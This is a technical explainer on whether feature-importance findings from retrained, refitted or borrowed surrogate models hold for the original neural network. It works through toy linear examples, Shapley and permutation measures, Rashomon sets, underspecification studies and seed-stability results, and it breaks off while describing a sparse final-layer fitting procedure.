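# When Findings from a Retrained Surrogate Model Hold for the Original Network

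## What a surrogate model is and which questions it can answer

A surrogate model, or proxy, is a model that people study to learn about another model, called the original. The original is a trained neural network with fixed weights, usually one already in use. Most such studies ask which features the original relies on. These may be input features, which are parts of what the model receives (a pixel, a word, a column of a table), or deep features, each of which is the activation of one unit in a late layer. People use surrogates because the original is hard to interpret, inaccessible, or awkward to probe. Findings from a surrogate describe the surrogate, and sometimes they don't carry over, meaning they aren't true of the original.

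Suppose a team runs a classifier that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. The network turns each photograph into about two thousand deep features, and its last layer, which is linear, computes each category's score as a weighted sum of those features. Two thousand weights per category are too many to interpret, so the team refits the last layer with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. This leaves about twenty features per category and lowers accuracy only a little. One of the remaining features for "ballplayer" responds to chain-link fences. The team pastes a fence into a photograph of something else, the refitted model classifies the edited photograph as "ballplayer", and the team files a bug report about the deployed classifier.

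Written out, the reasoning behind the bug report goes like this:

1. In the refitted model, a fence feature counts heavily towards "ballplayer", and adding a fence changes the answer.
2. The refitted model is nearly as accurate as the deployed classifier.
3. The two models rely on the same features. (This is the premise in doubt.)
4. Therefore the deployed classifier relies on fences to recognise ballplayers.

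The team checked the fence and the accuracy, but not whether the two models rely on the same features. Matching accuracy doesn't show that they do, since two models can reach the same score using different features. Although the models share every layer but the last, refitting that layer changes how much weight each deep feature gets, and the bug report is about the weight on a deep feature.

The fence example comes from Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), who edited such photographs by hand in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*. Their edits consistently changed the refitted model's prediction, but changed the original network's prediction only "in some cases". So the imaginary bug report would be right about some photographs and wrong about others. The team could find out which by running the edited photographs through the deployed classifier.

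### Measuring importance

"Relies on" needs a number behind it. Feature importance is a number for how much a feature matters, and it has no meaning until one names the model and the way of measuring. Take a toy model with two features, *bat* and *fence*, each either 0 or 1:

$$\text{score} = 3 \times \text{bat} + 1 \times \text{fence}$$

Each feature is present in half of the photographs, independently of the other, and the model makes no errors. The photograph under study has both, so its score is 4. Four common measures then give:

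- Weight size: read off the coefficient. Bat 3, fence 1.
- Ablation: blank the feature and record how the output changes. Bat 3, fence 1.
- Permutation: shuffle the feature's values among the photographs and record how much the average squared error rises. Bat 4.5, fence 0.5.
- Shapley value: reveal the features one at a time, in every possible order, and average how far the expected output moves when this feature arrives. Bat 1.5, fence 0.5.

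The bat ranks first on all four measures. Its lead is three to one on most of them but nine to one under permutation, because the error is squared, so there is little use in comparing numbers across measures. Weight size and permutation describe the model over a whole dataset, while the ablation and Shapley figures here are for a single photograph. Importance for a single prediction is called attribution.

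The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a joint payoff among the players. For feature $i$ among $M$ features,

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!} \sum_{R} \left[ v(S^R \cup i) - v(S^R) \right]$$

where $R$ runs over all the orders in which the features can arrive, $S^R$ is the set that arrived before $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. For a linear model with independent features the sum collapses to the weight times the feature's distance from its average. For the bat that is 3 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.5. The two values add up to 2, the gap between this photograph's score of 4 and the average score of 2.

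Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods*, found 26 published methods that remove features and measure the effect. The methods differ in how they remove features, what they measure (a prediction, or the error over a dataset), and how they reduce the results to one number. Most change the input and leave the weights alone, but five of the methods in their table train separate models on subsets of the features, and two more train a surrogate. Anyone who uses one of those seven is studying a model other than the original, perhaps without meaning to.

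The formulas make this visible. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, an R package for importance measures, define permutation importance and leave-one-covariate-out importance (LOCO) side by side:

$$\text{Permutation}_j = \text{Err}(f, D_j^{\text{shuffled}}) - \text{Err}(f, D)$$

$$\text{LOCO}_j = \text{Err}(f_{-j}, D) - \text{Err}(f, D)$$

Here $\text{Err}(f, D)$ is the average error of model $f$ on the data $D$, and $D_j^{\text{shuffled}}$ is the same data with the values of feature $j$ shuffled. Permutation importance uses the same model $f$ in both terms, while LOCO uses $f_{-j}$, a model refitted without feature $j$. Suppose bats and fences always appear together in the toy world. Shuffling the bat raises the error by 4.5, because the model still relies on the bat. Refitting without the bat doesn't raise the error, because the new model puts a weight of 4 on the fence and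 makes no errors. The bat is therefore very important by permutation importance and not important at all by LOCO. The term "ablation" is ambiguous, because the table by Covert and colleagues gives "feature ablation" as another name for LOCO, which retrains, while many people use "ablation" for blanking an input.

### Where surrogates come from

Retraining means fitting some or all of a model's weights again, with some change to the data, the objective, the architecture, the constraints or the random seed. It accounts for most surrogates, though not all:

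- Refit a part. The team in the fence case kept the network and fitted only its last layer again.
- Retrain on altered data. Remove-and-retrain tests, for instance, blank the supposedly important pixels throughout the training set and train a new network on what remains.
- Train a model to imitate. A small decision tree or a linear formula learns to reproduce the original's outputs, whether or not those outputs are correct.
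- Borrow. Somebody else has already trained a model of the same general kind, and it happens to be open.

Surrogates differ in what they share with the original. A refitted model shares most of the original's weights. A model retrained on altered data shares the training procedure and much of the dataset. An imitator is known to share the original's outputs only on the inputs where the two were compared. A borrowed model may have only a similar task in common with the original, and if the original is closed, outsiders can't check how similar the training was.

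In the fence case, the surrogate is useful because it is easier to interpret, with twenty weights in place of 2,048. With language models, the reason for using a surrogate is more often lack of access. Most widely deployed language models are available only through interfaces that reveal, at most, the probabilities of a few likely next tokens. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) had to leave the Claude and GPT-5 families out of its comparison because their interfaces revealed no probabilities. An outside auditor who wants to examine a closed model's internals has to examine an open model instead and hope the findings carry over. The paper compared eleven models on classification tasks and found that models that give the same answer often differ in which parts of the input drive it. The premise of the bug report is therefore doubtful here too, where the models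 share no layers.

Another reason to train a surrogate is that ablation removes part of the input, and the original network may never have seen such inputs in training. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) give an example in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Suppose we train a classifier to judge the sentiment of single words, then measure a word's importance by replacing it with a mask token. Every ablated input is then the same single mask token, which never appeared in the training data. The classifier's output for it comes largely from the random seed and the designer's settings, and every word's importance score depends on that output. A surrogate trained on inputs with parts removed avoids this problem, but Hase and colleagues object that scores computed with it may not reflect the network that does the task.

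A surrogate can also reduce the computation needed to explain a prediction. An exact Shapley value requires the model's expected output for every subset of the features, and thirty features have over a billion subsets. If the surrogate is linear and the features are independent, each feature's Shapley value takes one multiplication.

### What an importance claim can be about

Whether this is a problem depends on the question being asked. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, discuss a data scientist who worries that a tennis racket detector responds to the person holding the racket. They use the example to show that "debug the model" is too vague a request, and that the team must say which bug it is looking for. We can be more specific than they are, because the worry could still mean several things. Does this detector, with its current weights, use the person?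 Do detectors trained this way tend to use the person? Does the presence of a person help predict a racket, whatever model is used?

Burk and colleagues call the corresponding quantities model importance, learner importance and importance for the data-generating process. Papers often report an importance score without specifying which of the three it is.

An auditor wants model importance. A regulator who asks whether a bank's loan model uses postcodes is asking about the particular weights that were used to turn people down. She can use a retrained model to decide where to look, but for little else. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) argues in its appendix that retraining on a subset of the features measures how low the error could go with those features alone, which is "a statement about the learning problem, not about the deployed model". If the deployed model never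 learned a useful interaction between two features in the data, retraining will still show that interaction as important. This argument favors the paper's own method, which needs no retraining, but doesn't depend on it. Without retraining, the error bars also exclude the randomness of training.

A developer choosing a training recipe, by contrast, needs evidence from retrained models. Suppose she wants to know whether heavy cropping of the training photographs makes detectors rely less on the person. Her current weights are only one possible result of the recipe, and the next run may differ, so a single model, even the deployed one, is too small a sample. Burk and colleagues built their package to warn anyone who attempts this kind of inference with fewer than ten resampled fits.

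The retrained models have to come from the recipe she is asking about. The sparse last layer in the fence case came from a recipe with an extra penalty, so it is weak evidence even about how the ordinary recipe behaves. Small changes in procedure can change which model is being explained. *LOCO-AdaMP* (2026) compares three leave-one-covariate-out methods that have the same name and nearly the same formula but measure different things because they explain different models. One explains a model fitted only to the training split, another explains an ensemble whose members were each trained on a random patch of the data, and the third explains an ensemble whose patches are chosen adaptively.

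A scientist who trains a network on gene activity in patients with a disease wants to know which genes carry information about the outcome. She can learn something about this from any model that predicts well, so she can retrain the network or use a different kind of model altogether. Ideally, she would study the best possible predictor. Nobody has it, so Burk and colleagues recommend approximating it with the strongest model one can find by searching over many model types. They also caution that a feature's importance doesn't show that it causes the outcome, however good the model is.

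### True to the model or true to the data

The same distinction appears in an argument about Shapley values. Computing $v(S)$, the expected output when only some features are known, requires filling in the others. The observational version fills them in from cases that resemble the current one, so if a fence is known to be present, a bat is likely to be filled in too. The interventional version fills in each unknown feature without regard to the known ones.

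$$v_{\text{obs}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S] \qquad v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$$

Interventional and observational Shapley values agree when the features are independent. They can differ when bats and fences always appear together, as in the earlier example. If the model's score is 4 × bat, it ignores fences, and the interventional values for a photograph with both are 2 for the bat and 0 for the fence. The observational values are 1 and 1. The fence gets half of the observational credit because its presence implies that there is a bat.

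Critics of the observational version think this refutes it. Its defenders answer that the interventional version has to query the model about impossible inputs, such as a bat without a fence in a world where every bat has one. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think both sides are partly right. They argue that interventional values are true to the model while observational values are true to the data, and that the choice depends on the application.

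They offer an experiment for each. For the model side, they trained a logistic regression on records from a peer-to-peer lending site to predict default. For each hypothetical applicant, they then set up to ten features to their averages, in order of importance. Predicted risk fell much faster when the interventional values set the order. This result was guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value is its weight times its distance from the average, which is also how much the score moves when the feature is set to its average. The experiment still illustrates that an applicant gains nothing from changing a feature that the bank's model ignores.

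For the data side, the researchers took the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia and simulated a drug response from 40 genes chosen at random, so they knew the right answer. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model whose penalty tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by observational values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional values did. They then fitted an Elastic Net, whose penalty shares weight among correlated genes, to the same data. With that model, the interventional values did about as well as the observational values had done with the Lasso. Preparing the observational calculation took six hours on a laptop, while fitting the Elastic Net took seconds. A scientist can therefore get a better answer faster by changing the model, at least when the true relationship is a simple sum, as it was here. The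 change wouldn't help someone auditing the Lasso, because the Elastic Net has different weights.

The interventional version is perhaps the better choice for most audits, but the same paper gives an example where the observational version is useful. The researchers trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. The observational values still gave body mass index some importance, because it correlates with the features the model uses. If the omitted feature were ethnicity, an auditor looking for hidden discrimination would want to see that value, because it would show that the model's outputs correlate with ethnicity. That is a different complaint from saying that the model takes ethnicity as an input.

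Researchers still disagree about how to fill in features. Covert, Lundberg and Lee argue in *Explaining by Removing* (2020) that the observational way is the only one consistent with the ordinary rules of probability. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) calls the debate over when to use which method "ongoing", and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the choice "a source of controversy".

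Observational values depend only on a model's outputs for inputs that actually occur. If a surrogate and the original agree on all of those inputs, their observational values are identical, even if they compute their outputs differently. For example, when bats and fences always appear together, the toy models 3 × bat + 1 × fence and 4 × bat both get observational values of 1 for the bat and 1 for the fence. Their interventional values are 1.5 and 0.5 for the first model, but 2 and 0 for the second. So a surrogate can match the original's outputs and observational attributions on every photograph without showing whether the original uses the fence. An auditor who reports that the explanations agree should say whether she compared observational or interventional values.

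### When the surrogate is the model in use

All of this assumes that the model studied and the model in use are different. If the team in the fence case deploys its refitted classifier, it no longer needs the doubtful premise, because its findings about the last layer are then findings about the deployed system. The team does have to accept the small loss of accuracy.

Hase and colleagues similarly train the task network itself on texts with blanked words, rather than training a second network to handle them. For every text in a batch, they add a copy that keeps between 5 and 50 per cent of the words and has the same label. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets. Blanking words then tests the network that does the task, on a kind of input it was trained on.

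Replacing the classifier only works for decisions made after the switch. The old classifier made the earlier decisions with different weights, so if someone complains about one of them, the old classifier is still the original and the new one is a surrogate for it.

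## Why retraining can change which features a model uses

Features carry overlapping information. Bats and fences tend to appear in the same photographs, and an applicant's income is correlated with her postcode, so a model can get much of the same information from either feature in each pair. Many ways of dividing the weight between overlapping features predict almost equally well, so incidental details of the training run, much more than accuracy, determine which division a model learns.

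### Two readings of one signal

Suppose we want to predict a signal $s$ that has variance 1, so the target is $y = s$. We can't observe $s$ itself, but we have two noisy readings of it:

$$x_1 = s + e_1, \quad \text{Var}(e_1) = 0.1 \qquad\qquad x_2 = s + e_2, \quad \text{Var}(e_2) = 0.2$$

The signal and the two noises are independent and average zero. Least squares finds the weights with the smallest average squared error by solving

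$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1.2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} w_1 \\ w_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix contains the variances of the readings and the covariance between them, and the right-hand side contains their covariances with the target. The solution is $w_1 = 0.625$ and $w_2 = 0.3125$, so the reading with half the noise gets twice the weight. This model explains 93.75 per cent of the target's variance (R² = 0.9375).

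Now suppose the model can use only $x_1$. The best weight is 1/1.1, or 0.909, and R² is also 0.909, less than 0.03 below that of the two-feature model. The outputs of the two models have a squared correlation of 0.97, so an engineer who plotted one against the other would probably accept the $x_1$-only model as a stand-in, even though it ignores $x_2$, which has a third of the total weight in the two-feature model.

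If the instrument that measures $x_2$ develops a fault that adds 2 to every reading, the two-feature model's output changes by 0.3125 × 2 = 0.625, while the $x_1$-only model's output stays the same. Anyone who tested for the fault on the $x_1$-only model would wrongly conclude that it doesn't affect the system. The correlation of 0.97 doesn't reflect this difference, because it describes only inputs on which the two readings rise and fall together.

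When the features overlap more, accuracy is an even worse guide to which ones a model uses. If the variance of both noise terms falls to a tenth, the weights barely change (0.66 and 0.33), and the fault still moves the two-feature model's output by 0.66. But ignoring $x_2$ now lowers R² only from 0.993 to 0.990.

In this example a restriction to one feature caused the change, but ordinary training can cause one without any restriction. Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly takes a small step that lowers the error. Here the error rises steeply when the sum of the two weights is wrong and only gently when the split between them is wrong, so descent corrects the sum about 14 times faster than the split. By the time it has removed 99 per cent of the starting error in the sum, it has removed only about 27 per cent of that in the split. Two runs that start from different random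 weights and stop at that point will have almost the same sum but different splits. Longer training removes this difference in a linear model, because every run eventually reaches weights of 0.625 and 0.3125. Neural networks generally have many solutions with equally low error, so even long runs can reach different ones.

### The Rashomon set and model class reliance

Since many models do about equally well, one can ask how much any of them could rely on a feature. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turn this into a definition. They start from the Rashomon set, whose name refers to the Kurosawa film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. It contains every model in a chosen class $\mathcal{F}$ whose error exceeds that of a reference model by no more than a margin $\epsilon$:

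$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \text{Err}(f) \le \text{Err}(f_{\text{ref}}) + \epsilon \}$$

Their measure of importance, model reliance, is permutation importance written as a ratio instead of a difference:

$$MR_j(f) = \frac{\text{Err}(f, D_j^{\text{shuffled}})}{\text{Err}(f, D)}$$

A value of 1 means that shuffling makes no difference, and a value of 2 means that it doubles the error. Model class reliance is the range of this number over the whole Rashomon set:

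$$\left[ \min_{f \in \mathcal{R}(\epsilon)} MR_j(f), \; \max_{f \in \mathcal{R}(\epsilon)} MR_j(f) \right]$$

For linear models the paper gives a formula for model reliance in terms of weights and covariances. With the covariances of our example, it reduces to

$$MR_2(f) = 1 + \frac{2\, w_2 (1 - w_1)}{\text{Err}(f)}$$

The two-feature model has an error of 0.0625, so its reliance on $x_2$ is 1 + 2 × 0.3125 × 0.375 / 0.0625 = 4.75. With this model as the reference and all linear models as the class, a margin of 0.0284 is just wide enough to admit the $x_1$-only model. The model in this set that relies most on $x_2$ has weights of about 0.31 and 0.62.

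| Model | Weights on $x_1$, $x_2$ | R² | Reliance on $x_1$ | Reliance on $x_2$ | Output shift when $x_2$ gains 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-feature | 0.625, 0.3125 | 0.9375 | 14.75 | 4.75 | 0.625 |
| $x_1$-only | 0.909, 0 | 0.909 | 21 | 1 | 0 |
| Heaviest on $x_2$ | 0.31, 0.62 | 0.909 | 3.6 | 10.3 | 1.23 |

The $x_1$-only model and the model that relies most on $x_2$ have the same accuracy, but the fault does not affect the first and affects the second twice as strongly as it affects the two-feature model.

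Model class reliance on $x_2$ runs from 1 to about 10.3, so we can't tell from a linear model's accuracy whether it uses $x_2$. For $x_1$ the range is about 3.6 to 21.5, which is well above 1, so every model in the set gets some of its accuracy from $x_1$, including those we have never examined. A model can't be at the low end of both ranges. To show this trade-off, *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) maps each good model to its reliance on all features at once, which for our three models gives the pairs (14.75, 4.75), (21, 1) and (3.6, 10.3).

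The ranges depend on the margin, which the analyst has to choose. A margin of 0.01 excludes the $x_1$-only model, and every remaining linear model has a weight on $x_2$ between 0.13 and 0.50. With that margin, we would conclude that all good models use $x_2$.

LOCO would assign $x_2$ much less importance than shuffling does. Removing $x_2$ and refitting raises the error by 0.028, while shuffling it in the two-feature model raises the error by 0.234. Fisher and colleagues therefore don't count LOCO as a measure of reliance.

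They applied model class reliance to COMPAS, a proprietary model that American courts use to predict reoffending. They had criminal records and COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, but not the model itself. They calculated the lowest and highest reliance on race and sex among all the models in a flexible class that predicted the scores well, rather than training one surrogate and measuring its reliance. They had to assume that at least one good model in the class relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does, which is much weaker than assuming that a particular surrogate does. They concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the score.

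However, they described computing these ranges for neural networks as an open problem. Sampling error is another difficulty. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) reports that existing importance measures for Rashomon sets are unstable. Most of the evidence about neural networks therefore comes from the cruder method of retraining the network several times and seeing what changes.

### Underspecification

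D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but isn't used in training. One of their examples resembles the two readings of $s$. Polygenic risk scores are linear models that predict a trait from genetic variants, and neighbouring variants are often so strongly correlated that practitioners keep only one from each cluster. Using data from a mostly British population, the researchers built 1,000 scores for the pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice of variants. The scores did about equally well on British test data. Their accuracy varied far more on people whom the study classed as non-British, and a score's accuracy on the British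 data hardly predicted its accuracy on this group (the rank correlation was 0.135). Presumably, some variants are strongly correlated in one population but not in the other.

The paper distinguishes this from a more familiar problem, in which a misleading feature improves accuracy on the training data. It cites a skin-lesion classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The ink reflects the doctor's judgement, which may draw on information missing from the photograph, so a model that ignores the ink is less accurate on that data. If a surrogate trained on the same photographs relies on the ink, the original probably does too. That inference isn't justified when a model can replace the feature with another and remain about as accurate.

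To detect underspecification, the researchers retrained a model many times, changing only the random seed or a similar detail. They checked that ordinary accuracy stayed the same, then ran stress tests on inputs that differed from the training data in some chosen way. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. Ordinary accuracy averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, over twenty times as much. Brightness changes produced a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, so the seed mattered much more for some tests than for others. Pairs of networks disagreed on 16 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 51 per cent of those in ObjectNet, a set that shows everyday objects in unusual positions and places.

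A spread in accuracy shows that the networks differ, but not which feature is responsible. The paper's language experiments measured reliance on one feature, gender. The researchers pretrained BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, five times with different seeds, and fine-tuned each copy 20 times per task. Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further, usually on a smaller dataset. One task was to score how similar two sentences are. The researchers compared the score for "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with the score for "a man is walking" and "a doctor is walking". They repeated this for many professions and correlated the gap for each profession with the percentage of its workers who are women.

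Across the 100 models this correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although accuracy on the task stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, the correlation with gender statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, while accuracy ranged only from 0.960 to 0.965. Earlier work comparing different types of model on that task had found correlations between 0.31 and 0.55, so changing the seed made about as much difference as changing the type of model. More accurate models didn't reliably show stronger or weaker gender correlations (the rank correlations were 0.21 and 0.08), so an auditor couldn't have used test scores to pick out the less stereotyped models.

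D'Amour and colleagues conclude that the results of a stress test apply to the one trained model tested, not to its architecture or training method. An auditor who retrains a pronoun model and finds that it relies strongly on gender therefore still has to test the original.

### Attributions from one seed to the next

Other researchers have compared attributions directly. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) found that changing a text classifier's seed altered, on average, 40 to 60 per cent of its most important units. Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, compared models that perform a task nearly equally well and concluded that their explanations can contradict one another.

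Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) give the most detailed numbers in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*. They trained 500 networks on each of five tabular datasets, changing only the seed, and another 500 with the seed fixed and one training example removed. For every test case, they took the gradient of the prediction with respect to each input feature, which measures how much a tiny change in that feature would move the output. They then counted how many of the five highest-ranked features two networks shared. As a baseline, they compared the gradients for different test cases within one network.

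| Dataset | Same case, new seed | Same case, one training example removed | Different cases, same network |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Adult (income) | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Seizure | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Warfarin dosing | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.55 |

*Share of the top five features in common, on average. The baseline column comes from the seed experiment.*

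On German Credit, two networks that differed only in their seed shared between one and two of their top five reasons for the same applicant. That is barely more than the overlap between one network's reasons for two different applicants. On Adult, the two networks shared about four. On every dataset in the table, removing a training example changed the ranking less than changing the seed did.

Some of this variation may come from using gradients as the measure. A gradient describes an extremely small neighbourhood of the input, and a network's output can fluctuate there without much effect on how it responds when a feature changes by a realistic amount. Consistent with this, the paper proves that for any binary classifier there is another that assigns the same label to every input but has arbitrarily different gradients, except very close to the decision boundary. The construction takes any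 bounded, continuous and piecewise smooth function and adds a constant to it in each region where the original classifier gives a single label. The constant gives the output the sign that the label requires without changing the gradient.

The theorem concerns labels, though, which discard much of the information in a model's scores. If two models give the same *score* at every point in a region, they also have the same gradients there. Comparing scores is therefore a stricter test than comparing labels, but as with the bats and fences, the test has to include inputs that contain one of the overlapping features without the other.

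Coarser measurements seem to change less when a model is retrained. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into regions, ranks the regions by attribution, and correlates the rankings of different models. It retrains two image classifiers, ResNet50 and InceptionV3, with several seeds and reports that most of these correlations hardly changed. So a claim that a network relies on the corner of an X-ray might still hold after retraining even if a claim about particular pixels doesn't. The result doesn't show that the attribution for any single image is stable.

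All of these networks are small by current standards. Pretraining a frontier language model dozens of times with different seeds would cost far too much, so there is little direct evidence on how much the seed affects which features the model uses. Chlenski and colleagues found that separately trained language models often give the same answer for different reasons, but those models also differ in data and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the seed.

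### Different algorithms for the same task

Networks can also differ in how they combine features after they have picked them. A well-studied case is modular addition, which is addition on a clock face: on a twelve-hour clock, 8 + 6 = 2. Nanda and colleagues had worked out how one small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, does this sum. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) summarises the procedure, known as the Clock algorithm:

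1. Turn each number into an angle on a circle.
2. Add the two angles with a trigonometric identity.
3. For each possible answer, rotate back by that answer's angle. The right answer brings the hand back to zero and gets the highest score.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) trained similar networks and found that many of them did something else, which its authors call the Pizza algorithm. Roughly speaking, the network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle instead of adding their angles. If the angles are $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$, the horizontal coordinate of the midpoint is

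$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b) = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{\theta_a - \theta_b}{2}\right) \cos\!\left(\tfrac{\theta_a + \theta_b}{2}\right)$$

The second factor depends on the sum, which the network has to compute, but the first depends on the difference and shrinks towards zero when the numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle. A single circle therefore gives little information about the sum of such pairs, and the network has to combine several circles. The choice between Clock and Pizza flipped sharply with changes in the network's width and the strength of its attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the input. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of Pizza in parallel.

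*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) disputes the apparent finding of *The Clock and the Pizza* that a small architectural change yields a different mechanism. It examines a Pizza network and a Clock network and argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a classical method for recovering a number from its remainders, "despite their low level differences". Relabelling the inputs made the Pizza neurons look the same as simpler ones.

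Both papers can be right, since they describe the networks at different levels. Whether a surrogate's finding holds for the original can also depend on the level of the claim. Modular addition has no redundant inputs, because the answer depends on both numbers. Every accurate network therefore has to use both, and a finding that an accurate surrogate uses the first number would also hold for the original. A finding that one neuron responds to the difference between the numbers might not hold even for a network of slightly different width. The tools researchers use to identify internal features add further variation. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of features that sparse autoencoders recovered again under a new seed fell from 91.8 per cent for small autoencoders to 54.5 per cent for large ones.

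### What fine-tuning leaves in place

The evidence so far mostly concerns networks retrained from random weights, but many surrogates don't start that way. A fine-tuned copy, for example, starts with the original's weights, and light fine-tuning may change them only a little.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash et al., 2024) studied how a Llama language model keeps track of where objects are, such as which box contains the apple. The researchers located the parts of the network that do this, then examined versions of the model that others had fine-tuned, including on arithmetic. Largely the same parts did the job in every version, in roughly the same way. The fine-tuned models were better at the task mainly because they handled information about position better.

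This result supports studying a fine-tuned copy, or studying a public base model when the fine-tuned version is closed. But it covers only one ability in one family of models, and a feature's importance can still differ between two models that share a mechanism. In the earlier example, fine-tuning that halved the weight on $x_2$ would halve the effect of the fault, even though the model would still compute a weighted sum of two readings.

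The BERT experiments also suggest that what a network learns in pretraining persists. On the pronoun task, models from the same pretraining run clustered in how strongly they relied on gender, even after 20 separate fine-tunings. But models within a cluster still differed, so fine-tuning alone also changed this reliance.

Image classifiers show both effects as well. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger classifier from a single pretrained checkpoint. Pairs of them disagreed about 6.4 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs, against 16 per cent for the ResNet-50 networks trained from scratch. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of fine-tuning, because the larger classifier is also more accurate (86.2 per cent), and models that make fewer mistakes have fewer chances to disagree. When the researchers altered the contrast of the photographs, accuracy had a standard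 deviation of 1.9 points across the fine-tuned copies, compared with 0.8 across the ResNet-50 networks. A shared starting point evidently doesn't determine how a model handles inputs that fine-tuning never covered.

### Which changes move reliance most

Nobody seems to have measured all of these changes on one scale, so any ranking has to be rough.

Switching to a different kind of model is probably one of the main reasons retraining changes which features a model uses. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) made 93,510 comparisons between models that gave identical predictions, across 24 tabular datasets. In 35.4 per cent of them, the rank correlation between the two models' Shapley values was below 0.5. Models of the same kind mostly agreed, and most of the disagreement came from pairs of different kinds, such as a tree-based model and a linear one. Thackshanaramana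 attributes this to differences in what each kind of model can represent. If an outcome depends on education multiplied by experience, a tree-based model can learn the product, while a linear model has to spread the credit over education, experience and whatever correlates with them.

This is a single-author preprint, and it counts predictions as identical when their labels match, even if their scores differ. With the data split fixed, pairs of models of the same kind agreed perfectly. This suggests that those models were nearly copies of each other, so the comparison may understate how much the seed matters for neural networks. Still, the direction of the result makes sense, because a new seed affects which of the available functions a model learns, while a new kind of model changes which functions are available.

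Changing the training labels can also change which features a model uses. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) studied models that predict whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. Many past defendants have no reliable label, often because they were detained and could not have missed court. Developers must decide how to handle these cases. The paper found that this decision could affect the models at least as much as the choice of model type, and that it changed how the models reached their decisions. An auditor who rebuilds such a model from public records, but labels the detained defendants differently from the original developers, may get a surrogate that relies on different features.

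A new seed for the whole training run probably has the next largest effect, followed by fine-tuning from a shared checkpoint, though the contrast results show that the order can reverse on unusual inputs. Removing one training example usually has the smallest effect. A restriction on how many features a model may use has no fixed place in this order because its effect depends on how tight it is. In the example with two readings, the restriction removed $x_2$ altogether.

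The dataset can matter more than the type of change. Removing one example from German Credit, which has only 800 records, left two networks sharing about half of their top five features. Two networks trained on Adult with different seeds shared more than four-fifths. So a developer can't tell from the size of the change alone whether findings from her surrogate hold for the original. She can get some evidence by training the surrogate several times with different seeds. If its most important features change from run to run, she has little reason to expect the original to share those from her first run. If they stay the same, the original is more likely to share them, but every run may have a restriction that the original never had.

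## Debugging through a sparse final layer

The surrogate in the fence case differs from the original only in its last layer, which Wong and colleagues refitted with a penalty that removes most of the weights. They also ran some of their experiments on both networks, so we can check how well findings from the surrogate hold for the original.

### Fitting the layer

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the training data through the frozen network and record the deep features. Rescale each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1.
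2. Fit a linear model from the features to the correct labels, with an elastic net penalty. Repeat this at 100 penalty strengths, starting with one that sets every weight to zero and ending at a thousandth of it. Statisticians call the resulting series of models a regularization path.
3. Choose one model from the path. Wong and colleagues took the sparsest one whose accuracy on held-out data was within 5 per cent of the best.
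4. Inspect the few features that still have a weight.

For ordinary regression, the elastic net minimises

$$\frac{1}{2N}\|X\beta + \beta_0 - y\|_2^2 + \lambda\left[\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\|\beta\|_2^2 + \alpha\|\beta\|_1\right]$$

Here $X$ contains the rescaled features of $N$ examples, $y$ contains the targets, $\beta$ contains the weights, and $\beta_0$ is a constant. The penalty's overall strength is $\lambda$, and $\alpha$ divides it between the squared weights and their absolute values. For a classifier, a classification loss replaces the squared error, but the penalty stays the same.

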